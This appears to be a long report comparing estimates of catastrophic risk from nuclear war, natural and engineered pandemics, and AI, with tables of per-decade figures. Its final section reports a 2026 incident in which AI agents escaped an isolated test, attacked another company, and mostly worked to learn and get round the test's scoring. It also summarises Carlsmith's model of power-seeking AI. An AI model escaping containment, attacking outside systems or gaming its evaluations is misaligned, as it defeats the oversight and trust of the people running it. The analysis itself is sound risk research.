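A nuclear war could also start by mistake. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimate how often the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch a nuclear strike in response. Their model follows the American warning procedure, in which officers hold a first conference when one sensor reports a possible missile, a second if another type of sensor confirms it, and a third, with the president, if the warning still looks real. From 1977 to 1983, they held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year, and either zero or two second-stage conferences. The United States has no known case of a third-stage conference. Russia had a rough equivalent in 1995, when its leaders had to decide whether a Norwegian research rocket was an incoming missile.

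There are many records of the early steps but almost none of the last, a leader's decision to launch. For a step that has never happened in *n* opportunities, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjust for the *n* times it didn't happen. This gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2). If the 1995 incident is the only opportunity, that average is one in three. Few people would expect a president to launch in response to one in three serious false alarms, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their approach's weakness may be most obvious here.

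Across 10,000 runs of the model with different inputs, the median probability of nuclear war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If false alarms are dangerous only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the bottom of that range falls to 0.001%.

A cost-benefit analysis for the coming year needs the mean to calculate the expected loss. The mean here is more than twice the median because some of the results are very high, and those results fit the historical record worst. If the annual probability were 7%, the chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without such a war would be only about 7%. Barrett and colleagues use those years to check that their mean is not implausibly high (the cut-off would be 8%). If they had also used them to give less weight to the highest results, the mean would have been lower.

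They note that their median is close to Hellman's estimate of 1% a year. This is weak confirmation, because his estimate covers all causes of nuclear war and theirs covers only one, and because they took their most likely rate of crises, 2% a year, from him.

The model is probably more useful for comparing policies, because some of the doubtful inputs affect the risk equally with and without a policy. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the model's median estimate of the risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%.

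Baum and colleagues try to cover every important route to nuclear war. They find 14 scenarios, which they sort into two branches:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of serious threats × chance that a threat prompts a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of attack × chance that such a belief prompts a launch)

Six of the 14 scenarios begin with a crisis short of war, a proxy war, or a conventional war in which a nuclear power is a main belligerent, each of which can escalate intentionally or inadvertently. The other eight begin when a government wrongly believes it is under nuclear attack. Tension between countries raises all four quantities in the formula at once, so the risk is concentrated in short periods. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk in the 66 years after 1955.

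Baum and colleagues do not put numbers into their formula. They collected 60 historical incidents, but calculating a probability from them would require knowing how close each came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about that.

### What near misses and eight decades without nuclear war can show

No country has attacked another with nuclear weapons since August 1945. If the risk had been 5% a year throughout, the chance of 81 years without an attack would have been less than 2%. At 1% a year it would have been 44%, and at 0.1% a year 92%. The record is therefore strong evidence against 5%, but only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%, because it is only about twice as likely at the lower rate. Most published estimates are around 1% or lower, so the record is of little help in choosing between them.

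The historical record is even weaker evidence about the risk of the largest wars. As Baum and colleagues point out, a war that killed nearly everyone would have left few people to look back at the record, so most people who examine it will find that no such war has happened, however high the risk was. This argument applies much less to smaller nuclear wars, which would have left many survivors.

Near misses seem to offer more information. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. A coin that teeters on its edge before landing on tails is more worrying than one that drops flat. Several near misses occurred on 27 October 1962. A Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without the required permission, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American destroyers used depth charges to force a submarine with a nuclear torpedo to the surface.

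It is hard to say how close these incidents came to war. Hellman thinks around 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used, since one of the two officers involved reportedly wanted to use it. Baum and colleagues describe conflicting accounts. In some, the commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and a fellow officer refused to allow the launch, while in others the submarine never came close to firing. Even if the first version is true, one argument between two officers is not enough to estimate how often such arguments end in a launch.

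A longer list of near misses does not automatically mean a higher risk. If an analyst counts every incident equally, doubling the number of incidents doubles the estimated rate of dangerous situations but roughly halves the estimated chance that any one of them leads to war, because all of them ended safely. The overall estimate therefore stays about where the years without a war had already put it. Near misses add information only when historians can judge, from other evidence, how close they came to war.

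In his work on case studies of nuclear risk, Andrew Bennett notes that the known cases will remain a biased and incomplete sample because governments keep some of the records classified. He thinks a fuller list could help establish a lower bound on the risk, though not a precise estimate. A threshold argument needs a lower bound, but the list alone can provide one only for how often dangerous situations arise. Someone still has to judge how often those situations would end in war.

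### What experts and forecasters expect

Most direct estimates are lower than Hellman's 1% a year. Luisa Rodriguez combined earlier estimates to get 0.38% a year for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. The Metaculus forecast of an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070 is equivalent to about 0.26% a year.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of specialists. In it, 110 experts on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance that, before 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%.

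The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the two questionnaires, and the median superforecaster spent about thirteen. Most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe, and few were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Williams and colleagues had emailed 514 specialists directly, so the 110 who finished may also differ from those who didn't reply.

The experts spread the risk fairly evenly across five possible conflicts: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the Korean Peninsula, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. A model that covers only the United States and Russia would therefore miss much of the risk they see. They also estimated how much particular events would raise the risk. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and a 25% chance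 that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by then, which would raise it by half. Violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, but the median expert gave it only a 5% chance. These forecasts date from the spring and summer of 2024 and don't reflect later events.

Williams and colleagues also asked what six policies would achieve:

- a secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states
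- "failsafe reviews", in which each of these states looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or mistake
- ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty by all of them
- a treaty to stop the production of material for bombs
- an end to the American president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons
- limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems

The median expert thought the whole package would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut the risk by 42%. These relative reductions are similar, but the experts' baseline risk by 2045 was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, so the absolute reductions are 2.5 and 0.42 percentage points respectively.

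Those figures assume that governments adopt all six policies, which neither group expected. The experts' median chance of the communications network being adopted was 15%, rising to 25% if a nonprofit team had $500 million to spend on persuading governments. Their median estimate was that the network would cut the risk by a quarter. The $500 million would then buy a 10pp better chance of removing a quarter of a 5% risk, an expected cut of 0.125pp by 2045. The superforecasters' medians were 10% without the money and 18% with it, for a 15% cut in a 1% risk, an expected cut of 0.012pp. The groups gave fairly similar answers about the policy, but the benefit per dollar differs tenfold, mostly because the experts' baseline risk is five times higher. These estimates assume that the policies reduce the risk, which is open to doubt because, as *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out,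 deterrence depends on some risk of war.

### From a nuclear war to billions of deaths

Shulman and Thornley need the probability of a war that kills at least 5 billion people, which is 500 times the survey's threshold of 10 million. Most of the other estimates don't specify a death toll. Baum and colleagues count any nuclear attack by one state on another as a nuclear war, and they note that the kind of inadvertent war Barrett and colleagues modelled could conceivably involve only a few weapons.

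Forecasters may not allow enough for differences in the death toll they are asked about. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity at 4% by 2100, or about 0.5% a decade. The superforecasters in the 2024 survey gave a 1% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045, also about 0.5% a decade. The tournament's threshold was some 80 times higher, so its estimate should have been clearly lower. The two groups had different members and answered at different times, but the match suggests that some of them were estimating the chance of a terrible nuclear war in general and paying little attention to the threshold.

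Explosions and fallout alone would be unlikely to kill 5 billion people. Estimates that high depend on the theory of nuclear winter, in which burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, temperatures fall and harvests fail. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people through famine. They calculated that 150 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cut food supplies to about 1,080 calories per person per day in the second year, even if people shared food equally, ate the crops they now feed to livestock and wasted nothing at home.

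The main dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires and found that far less would get there than Brian Toon and other nuclear winter researchers had estimated. Vasco Grilo, a critic of high estimates of extinction risk, calculates that Toon's work implies about 2,150 tonnes of soot in the stratosphere for each kiloton of explosive power used on cities, and Reisner's about 32 tonnes, a difference of nearly 70 times.

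The two rates differ enough to change whether a nuclear war could cause a global famine. Grilo calculates that, on the same assumptions about sharing and waste, food would fall below 1,910 calories per person once the stratosphere held about 84 million tonnes of soot. At his average of 121 kilotons per warhead, producing that much soot would take about 320 warheads on cities at Toon's rate and about 22,000 at Reisner's, which is more than the roughly 12,500 that existed worldwide in 2023. However, countries would be unlikely to share food equally, so many people could starve with much less soot.

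Shulman and Thornley treat Ord's entire 5% probability of full-scale nuclear war as a risk of 5 billion deaths. If only half of such wars killed that many, their combined risk from all three dangers would fall from 17% to 15% a century, or from 1.85% to about 1.6% a decade. The change is modest because AI contributes more to their total than nuclear war does. Halving the nuclear risk would matter much more to an analyst trying to justify a nuclear measure by itself.

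### The much lower estimate for extinction

Grilo combines two calculations to estimate that the annual probability of human extinction from nuclear war is about 6 × 10^-12, or 1 in 170 billion. This is less than a millionth of the yearly equivalent of the tournament superforecasters' median estimate.

To estimate the annual probability of human extinction from nuclear war, he multiplies three probabilities. He derives a 1.31% chance per year that a country detonates a nuclear weapon in war from a Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050. He puts the chance that such a war leaves the world short of food at 4.22%, using a simulation that draws on both sides' figures for soot. He uses 1 in a million for the chance that such a shortage leads to extinction. The product is 5.5 × 10^-10. He also extrapolates from the death tolls of past wars, which gives 6.4 × 10^-14, and takes the geometric mean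 of the two results.

The 1 in a million chance of extinction is the least convincing input. Grilo bases it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That lifespan suggests the chance of extinction in an ordinary year, but he applies it to years in which a nuclear war has left the world without enough food. The climate scientist Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter, guessed that the chance of extinction was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a war that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere.

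The extrapolation from past wars, which lowers the final estimate by a factor of more than 90, is also doubtful because almost all of those wars took place without nuclear weapons. With a result this small, the chance of an error in the model matters more than the calculation. If there is 1 chance in 1,000 that Grilo has missed something important and the real risk is 1 in a million a year, that possibility alone contributes 1 in a billion a year, well over a hundred times his estimate. Grilo agrees that people should be sceptical of models that produce such tiny risks, but he thinks unknown factors could as easily make his figure too high.

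Even so, his general conclusion holds after generous corrections. Without the extrapolation, and with Oman's higher guess of 1 in 10,000, the risk of extinction is about 1 in 18 million a year, still about 170 times lower than the superforecasters' figure. Grilo also has a good reason to expect survivors. Food would be scarce in most places, but in Xia's results Australia would produce more than usual in the second year after the war. Unequal sharing of food could therefore cause many more deaths and still make extinction less likely.

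This does little to lower the estimated risk of mass death. Multiplying Grilo's first two probabilities, 1.31% and 4.22%, gives a 0.055% chance per year, or 0.55% per decade, of a nuclear war that leaves the world short of food. That is close to Ord's estimate for full-scale nuclear war of 5% per century, or 0.51% per decade, even though Grilo's extinction estimate is tiny. A global food shortage need not kill 5 billion people, and Grilo lists several ways to limit the deaths, such as foreign aid, better rationing and foods that need little sunlight. But he disagrees with higher extinction estimates almost entirely over what happens after food runs short. Someone who counts only the deaths of people now alive can accept most of his argument and still be worried about nuclear war.

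The table converts the main estimates to a ten-year risk, on the assumption that the risk is the same every year.

| Source | Event | Published figure | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 estimate | Full-scale war from a Cuban-type crisis | 0.02–0.5% a year | 0.2–4.9% |
| Hellman, later estimate | Major nuclear war from any cause | About 1% a year | About 10% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Inadvertent US–Russia war | Median 0.9% a year (90% range 0.02–7%) | 8.6% (0.2–52%) |
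| Rodriguez | US–Russia nuclear war | 0.38% a year | 3.7% |
| Metaculus | Thermonuclear war | 11% before 2070 | 2.6% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 2.4% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.5% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | At least 10% of humanity killed | 4% by 2100 | 0.5% |
| Ord | Full-scale nuclear war | 5% in 100 years | 0.5% |
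| Grilo, first two factors | Nuclear war followed by a global food shortage | 0.055% a year | 0.55% |
| Grilo, final estimate | Human extinction | 6 × 10^-12 a year | 0.000000006% |

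## The probability of a catastrophic pandemic

Historians have recorded hundreds of epidemics, whereas no nuclear war between great powers has occurred. Their records describe natural pandemics, which mostly begin when a disease passes from animals to people. Engineered pandemics have no comparable record, and most people who estimate both kinds consider them far more dangerous, so the best data probably concern the smaller part of the risk. Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is 300 times his figure for natural ones. In the 2008 conference survey, the median estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.05% for a natural pandemic and 2% for an engineered one.

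### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, listed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, with death tolls and durations for 182 of them. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments changed the course of later epidemics, and they left out diseases that are still active, such as HIV/AIDS. For each epidemic they calculated an intensity, the number of deaths per year per 1,000 people in the world. The 1918–1920 influenza pandemic had an intensity of 5.7. COVID-19's was 0.33, based on deaths reported in its first 72 weeks.

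They then fitted a curve to these intensities. It gives the share of epidemics that are at least as intense as some value *i*:

share = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.40)

The factor of 0.38 accounts for the 62% of epidemics that the curve leaves out because they caused less than one death per million people a year. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, the formula gives a share of 2.6%, or about 1 epidemic in 38. For the 1918 pandemic, the share is 0.35%, or about 1 in 285.

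The yearly probability also depends on how many epidemics start in a year. If *n* start, and a share *s* of epidemics reach intensity *i*, the chance that none of the *n* does is (1 − *s*)^*n*. Marani and colleagues averaged this chance over the years from 2000 to 2019 and subtracted the average from one to get the yearly probability. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should occur about once in 129 years (0.8% a year), and one as intense as the 1918 pandemic about once in 877 years (0.1% a year). If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible within decades, the 877-year interval would shorten to 292 years.

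These are corrected figures. Marani and colleagues originally gave 59 years for COVID-19 and 400 for 1918, and the journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in 2023. The old numbers still circulate, for example in Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, which gives a 2% chance each year of a pandemic like COVID-19. The curve is the same in both versions, so the correction must have changed how the yearly probability was calculated from it.

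The correction also shows that an estimate with a narrow confidence interval can still be far off. The original interval for a COVID-like epidemic was 55 to 64 years, and the corrected estimate is more than twice its upper end. Marani and colleagues calculated these intervals by randomly varying each historical intensity by up to 50% and fitting the curve again. This accounts for errors in the records, but not for a mistake in the method or a curve of the wrong shape.

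Even the severity of COVID-19 is uncertain. The World Health Organization's estimates suggest the disease directly killed 11 to 12 million people in 2020 and 2021, about twice as many as governments reported. With that toll, the same curve puts the chance of a COVID-like epidemic at about 0.4% a year, or once in about 230 years.

### Simulating next year 100,000 times

In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, first released as a working paper in 2023, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues consider the historical record too small a sample of what could happen. Insurers have the same problem with earthquakes and floods, and deal with it by simulating large numbers of disasters. Madhav and colleagues did the same for pandemics. For each simulated outbreak, they drew the properties of the disease at random from ranges based partly on past outbreaks. A computer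 model then simulated the disease's spread through the world's population, allowing for travel, medical care and government countermeasures.

The result is an event catalogue, a list of the events in 100,000 simulated versions of next year. An event's annual probability is the share of those simulated years in which it occurs. They report a 0.6% annual probability that a respiratory pandemic kills more than 100 million people, which corresponds to 600 of the 100,000 years. They put the annual probability of at least 10 million deaths at 4.2%, and of at least 25 million at 2.6%.

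They estimate that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of occurring each year, about three times Marani and colleagues' figure. In the catalogue, a probability of 2–3% corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths, so the COVID-19 toll behind their estimate seems to include many deaths missing from the official count, which was 6.5 million at the end of 2022. If both studies use a full count of the dead, their estimates differ by at least a factor of five. Shulman and Thornley base their separate case for spending on pandemics on a once-a-century figure, which lies between the two published estimates.

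The catalogue also gives a rough probability for a repeat of 1918. Three years at an intensity of 5.7 would kill about 1.7% of humanity, or 130 million people today. The catalogue gives 0.5% a year for 110 million deaths and 0.3% for 150 million, so the probability of a repeat is about 0.4% a year. But historians disagree about how many people died in 1918. Madhav and colleagues mention a toll of up to 5% of humanity, or about 390 million people today. The catalogue's probability for a pandemic that large is below 0.1% a year.

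Madhav and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound on the total risk, because the estimates exclude laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, bacterial diseases and diseases unknown to science. Their confidence intervals cover only the chance variation between samples of simulated years, and they warn that the model itself is a source of larger uncertainties.

### Extending the curves to billions of deaths

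Five billion deaths in one year would be an intensity of over 600, more than 100 times that of 1918. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to about that intensity and estimated that a pandemic would kill most of humanity about once in 12,000 years or slightly less, assuming a vaccine or treatment took a year to develop and begin distributing. Scaling this estimate by the later correction gives roughly once in 25,000 years, or 0.04% a decade.

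The event catalogue suggests a much lower figure. Madhav and colleagues do not give a probability for 5 billion deaths, but it can be extrapolated from their results. They estimate that a once-in-100-years pandemic kills 68 million people and a once-in-1,000-years pandemic kills 220 million, so an event ten times as rare is about three times as deadly. Extrapolating at that rate gives 5 billion deaths once in about 450,000 years. That is probably an overestimate of the frequency, because the probability falls faster towards the end of the published range. On the curve that Marani and colleagues fitted, by contrast, an epidemic ten times as rare is 25 times as intense.

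So the catalogue gives the higher probability for a pandemic like COVID-19 and by far the lower one for a pandemic that kills billions. We can't tell from the data which is right about the larger pandemic, because neither method includes an observed case anywhere near that size. Small changes to the curve greatly change the probabilities this far beyond the observed cases. On Marani and colleagues' curve, the probability is inversely proportional to the intensity raised to the power 0.71. If the power were 1 for everything worse than 1918, the probability of 5 billion deaths would be about a quarter as high. If it were 1.5, the probability would be about a fortieth as high.

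With any power below 1, the curve also has no finite average, because rarer epidemics add more to the expected death toll than common ones do. An analyst using the curve to calculate expected deaths would have to choose a cut-off, which would mostly determine the answer.

There are reasons to doubt that any curve continues smoothly to the largest pandemics. Madhav and colleagues note that people might respond to a massive pandemic with far stricter measures than any in their model, which would save lives, or that society might collapse, which would cause many more deaths. They also show that the tail of the fitted distribution of outbreak sizes has become heavier as more outbreaks have occurred, so estimates from short records may be too low.

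Both studies are useful for pandemics that kill tens of millions of people, and the catalogue is perhaps useful for those that kill 100 million or more. Neither can provide the lower bound on probability that a threshold argument about 5 billion deaths would need.

### Three routes to an estimate for engineered pandemics

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk of human extinction from biological weapons or dangerous research in three ways. The estimates are meant only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

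They first used the 2% estimate from the 2008 conference survey, which is equivalent to about 0.02% a year. The survey directly addressed the event that interested them, but they considered the answers highly subjective and probably unreliable.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based a second estimate on a risk assessment of research on potentially pandemic pathogens by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. It had calculated that accidents in American laboratories could start a global pandemic with a probability of between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that only a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, which gave a range of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, for a final estimate of between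 1.6 × 10^-8 and 8 × 10^-7 a year.

The third estimate extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. For attacks with chemical or biological weapons, earlier research suggested that the chance of killing at least *x* people falls in proportion to *x*^(−0.5). The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, which gave an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10^(−6) a year. For wars, the exponent is −0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed a new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons would be responsible for the deaths, and a 10% chance of extinction afterwards, which gave 5 × 10^(−7) a year.

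The survey estimate is about 14,000 times the lowest laboratory estimate. Nearly all of the gap between the laboratory and survey estimates comes from the assumed probability of 1 in 10,000, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call somewhat arbitrary and excessively conservative. If the probability were 1 in 100, the top of the laboratory range would be 0.008% a year, and the survey estimate would be less than three times that.

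The extrapolation from past attacks starts by treating every attack as if it killed at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite from 1972 to 2014 caused any deaths. Counting only that incident would reduce the estimate about fortyfold. They instead expect the estimate to be too low, because past attacks can't reflect technology that might make advanced weapons much easier to build.

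This route is still relevant here because, before its final step, it uses the same threshold as Shulman and Thornley, more than 5 billion deaths. Without that step, which applies a 10% chance of extinction, the figures for attacks and wars add up to about 0.002% a year, or 0.02% a decade, for a biological catastrophe of that size.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated how high the extinction risk must be for reducing it to be worth the cost. They assumed that spending $250 billion over a century would remove 1% of the risk. They discounted later benefits by 5% a year, so they counted mainly people alive now and in the near future. They concluded that the spending is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.01% a year, but their own results imply a much lower threshold. At a risk of 0.014% a century, saving a year of life cost $190,000. That cost is inversely proportional to the risk, so it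 falls to $100,000, which they consider reasonable, when the risk is about 0.027% a century, or 0.00027% a year. The survey estimate is about 80 times this threshold, the estimate from past attacks is about half of it, and the laboratory estimates are 3 to 170 times too low to reach it. Roughly right inputs are therefore not enough here, because the decision depends on which method the analyst uses to estimate the risk.

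### What AI could add

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, might change the risk of an epidemic. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change it.

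The median expert estimated the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, on the assumption that LLMs had acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The higher figure is a judgement about a hypothetical case, and a system that does well on a written test may be much less help to someone in a laboratory.

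The baseline of 0.3% falls within Millett and Snyder-Beattie's range of 0.016% to 0.8% for a pandemic caused by research. This agreement only weakly supports either estimate, because the range is so wide and the two estimates cover somewhat different events.

It is more useful to compare the experts' forecasts with estimates for much larger catastrophes. Their threshold of 100,000 deaths is 50,000 times lower than Shulman and Thornley's. Ord's estimate of 3% a century is equivalent to about 0.03% a year. That would match the experts' baseline if 1 in 10 human-caused epidemics with 100,000 deaths became an existential catastrophe, or the higher rate of 1.5% a year if 1 in 50 did. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 1 in 10,000 for pandemics from laboratory research. The experts' forecasts don't cover how often a serious epidemic would become a civilisation-ending one, which is the question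 that separates the high estimates from the low ones.

In mid-2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to LLMs improves people's practical laboratory skills. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together once they knew the results and each other's forecasts, whereas estimates in the 2022 tournament did not converge despite a long debate about AI.

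The forecasters also said that if a future trial found that LLMs made people five times as successful, they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. They evidently think that laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles. The existing trial is already dated as evidence about current systems, because AI models have improved considerably since mid-2025.

### Whether the danger is overstated

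The philosopher David Thorstad is among those who think effective altruists have exaggerated catastrophic biological risk. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023) examines Ord's case for concern. It begins with an interview in which Ord argues that as biotechnology becomes easier to use, the number of people able to use it could grow by a factor of thousands or millions. A larger group is more likely to include one of the very few people who would want to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

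Ord's argument is a reason to expect the risk to rise, but it does not establish the starting level or the size of the increase. A group that wants to cause a catastrophe and has access to the technology may still be unable to cause one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction, and that no such group has yet been capable of posing a catastrophic threat. Vaccines, protective equipment and disease surveillance may also improve along with the technology that makes attacks easier.

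Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who think the danger deserves more attention, list several reasons to doubt that any disease could kill everyone. It would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance, and evade detection and treatment. In nature, deadlier diseases also often spread less well, but they argue that evolution's limits may not apply to a designed disease. They also point to Native American peoples who lost between 86% and 98% of their population after European diseases arrived. These losses show that a population can nearly disappear, but the peoples had no immunity and faced several new diseases at once, so the losses don't show that one disease could do the same to the whole world.

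Most of these doubts concern extinction, and a disease that never reached remote islands could still kill 5 billion people. However, the doubts about detection and treatment apply to both outcomes, and 5 billion deaths would be well over half of humanity. That is a larger share than the Black Death killed in Europe, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie put at over 25%.

Thorstad has also claimed that experts widely believe the existential risk from biology this century is quite low. Critics reply that he cited the views of only a few groups of researchers, too few to show what most experts think. The same objection could apply to the high estimates from Ord and the 2008 survey.

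Millett and Snyder-Beattie also reply that uncertainty should not reassure us, because when an estimate is tiny, a possible error in the method matters more than the estimate itself, as with Grilo's estimate for nuclear war. This is a good reason not to treat 10^-8 a year as established, but it doesn't show how much higher the figure should be. The same argument would apply equally to any imagined catastrophe with a tiny estimated probability.

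*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues separately that calculations of the value of preventing extinction often ignore background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity later. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's main calculation assumes that humanity would otherwise survive for 1.6 million years. If the risk from all causes stayed at Ord's 1 in 6 per century, humanity could expect to survive about six more centuries. This greatly weakens a case based on distant generations, but it makes little difference to one that counts only people now alive.

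The table converts the estimates to a ten-year risk, again on the assumption of a constant annual risk. The entry for the 1918 toll and the second figure for most of humanity are derived from the published results.

| Source | Event | Published or derived figure | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Natural pandemics** | | | |
| Marani and colleagues | As intense as COVID-19 | Once in 129 years | 7.5% |
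| Madhav and colleagues | As deadly as COVID-19 | 2–3% a year | 18–26% |
| Marani and colleagues | As intense as 1918 | Once in 877 years | 1.1% |
| Madhav and colleagues | About 130 million deaths (1918 toll scaled to today) | About 0.4% a year | About 4% |
| Madhav and colleagues | More than 100 million deaths | 0.6% a year | 5.8% |
| Marani and colleagues | Most of humanity killed | Once in under 12,000 years; about 25,000 after correction | About 0.08%; 0.04% |
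| **Engineered or human-caused pandemics** | | | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts' baseline | More than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, with AI capabilities | More than 100,000 deaths | 1.5% a year | 14% |
| Conference survey | At least 1 billion deaths | 10% by 2100 | 1.1% |
| Metaculus | Population falls by at least 10% within five years | 7.6% by 2100 | 1% |
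| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past attacks and wars | More than 5 billion deaths | About 0.002% a year | 0.02% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 3% in 100 years | 0.3% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | Human extinction | 2% by 2100 | 0.2% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past attacks | Human extinction | 1.4 × 10^-6 a year | 0.0014% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, past wars | Human extinction | 5 × 10^-7 a year | 0.0005% |
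| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, laboratory research | Existential catastrophe | 1.6 × 10^-8 to 8 × 10^-7 a year | 0.000016–0.0008% |

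## The probability of an AI catastrophe

AI has no record comparable to the crises over Cuba that Hellman could count or the centuries of epidemics available to Marani and colleagues. The nearest thing is a handful of recent incidents. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from an isolated test at OpenAI and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to a Czech news article, Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and get round it. An analyst could treat such an incident as Hellman treated the American missiles in Turkey, as a possible first step towards something worse. But the incidents are few and recent, the companies keep replacing the systems involved, and nobody has seen how often the later steps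 follow.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe depend on judgement at every stage. A few people have split the catastrophe into steps and estimated the probability of each, but in most surveys respondents give a single probability for the whole catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known step-by-step estimate in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he released in 2021. He was concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion. The systems also make plans and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them. He estimated the chance that such systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

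1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in such ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
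6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes nearly double the product, since using 80% for the first step and 50% for the third and fifth gives 9.9%.

Unlike Hellman, Carlsmith had no observed frequency for any step. But people can use his list to find where they disagree. Someone who expects companies to fix misbehaving systems because customers otherwise won't buy them will lower the third figure, and someone who expects governments to shut the systems down after the first disaster will lower the fifth.

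Dividing a disaster into many stages can make it look too unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any stage nearly certain, so multiplying their estimates gives a tiny probability. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump even odds of surviving each of six stages of the Republican nomination contest, and so about a 2% chance of winning it. Trump won the nomination. With six stages, estimating each at 60% gives an overall probability of 4.7%, while estimating each at 80% gives 26%.

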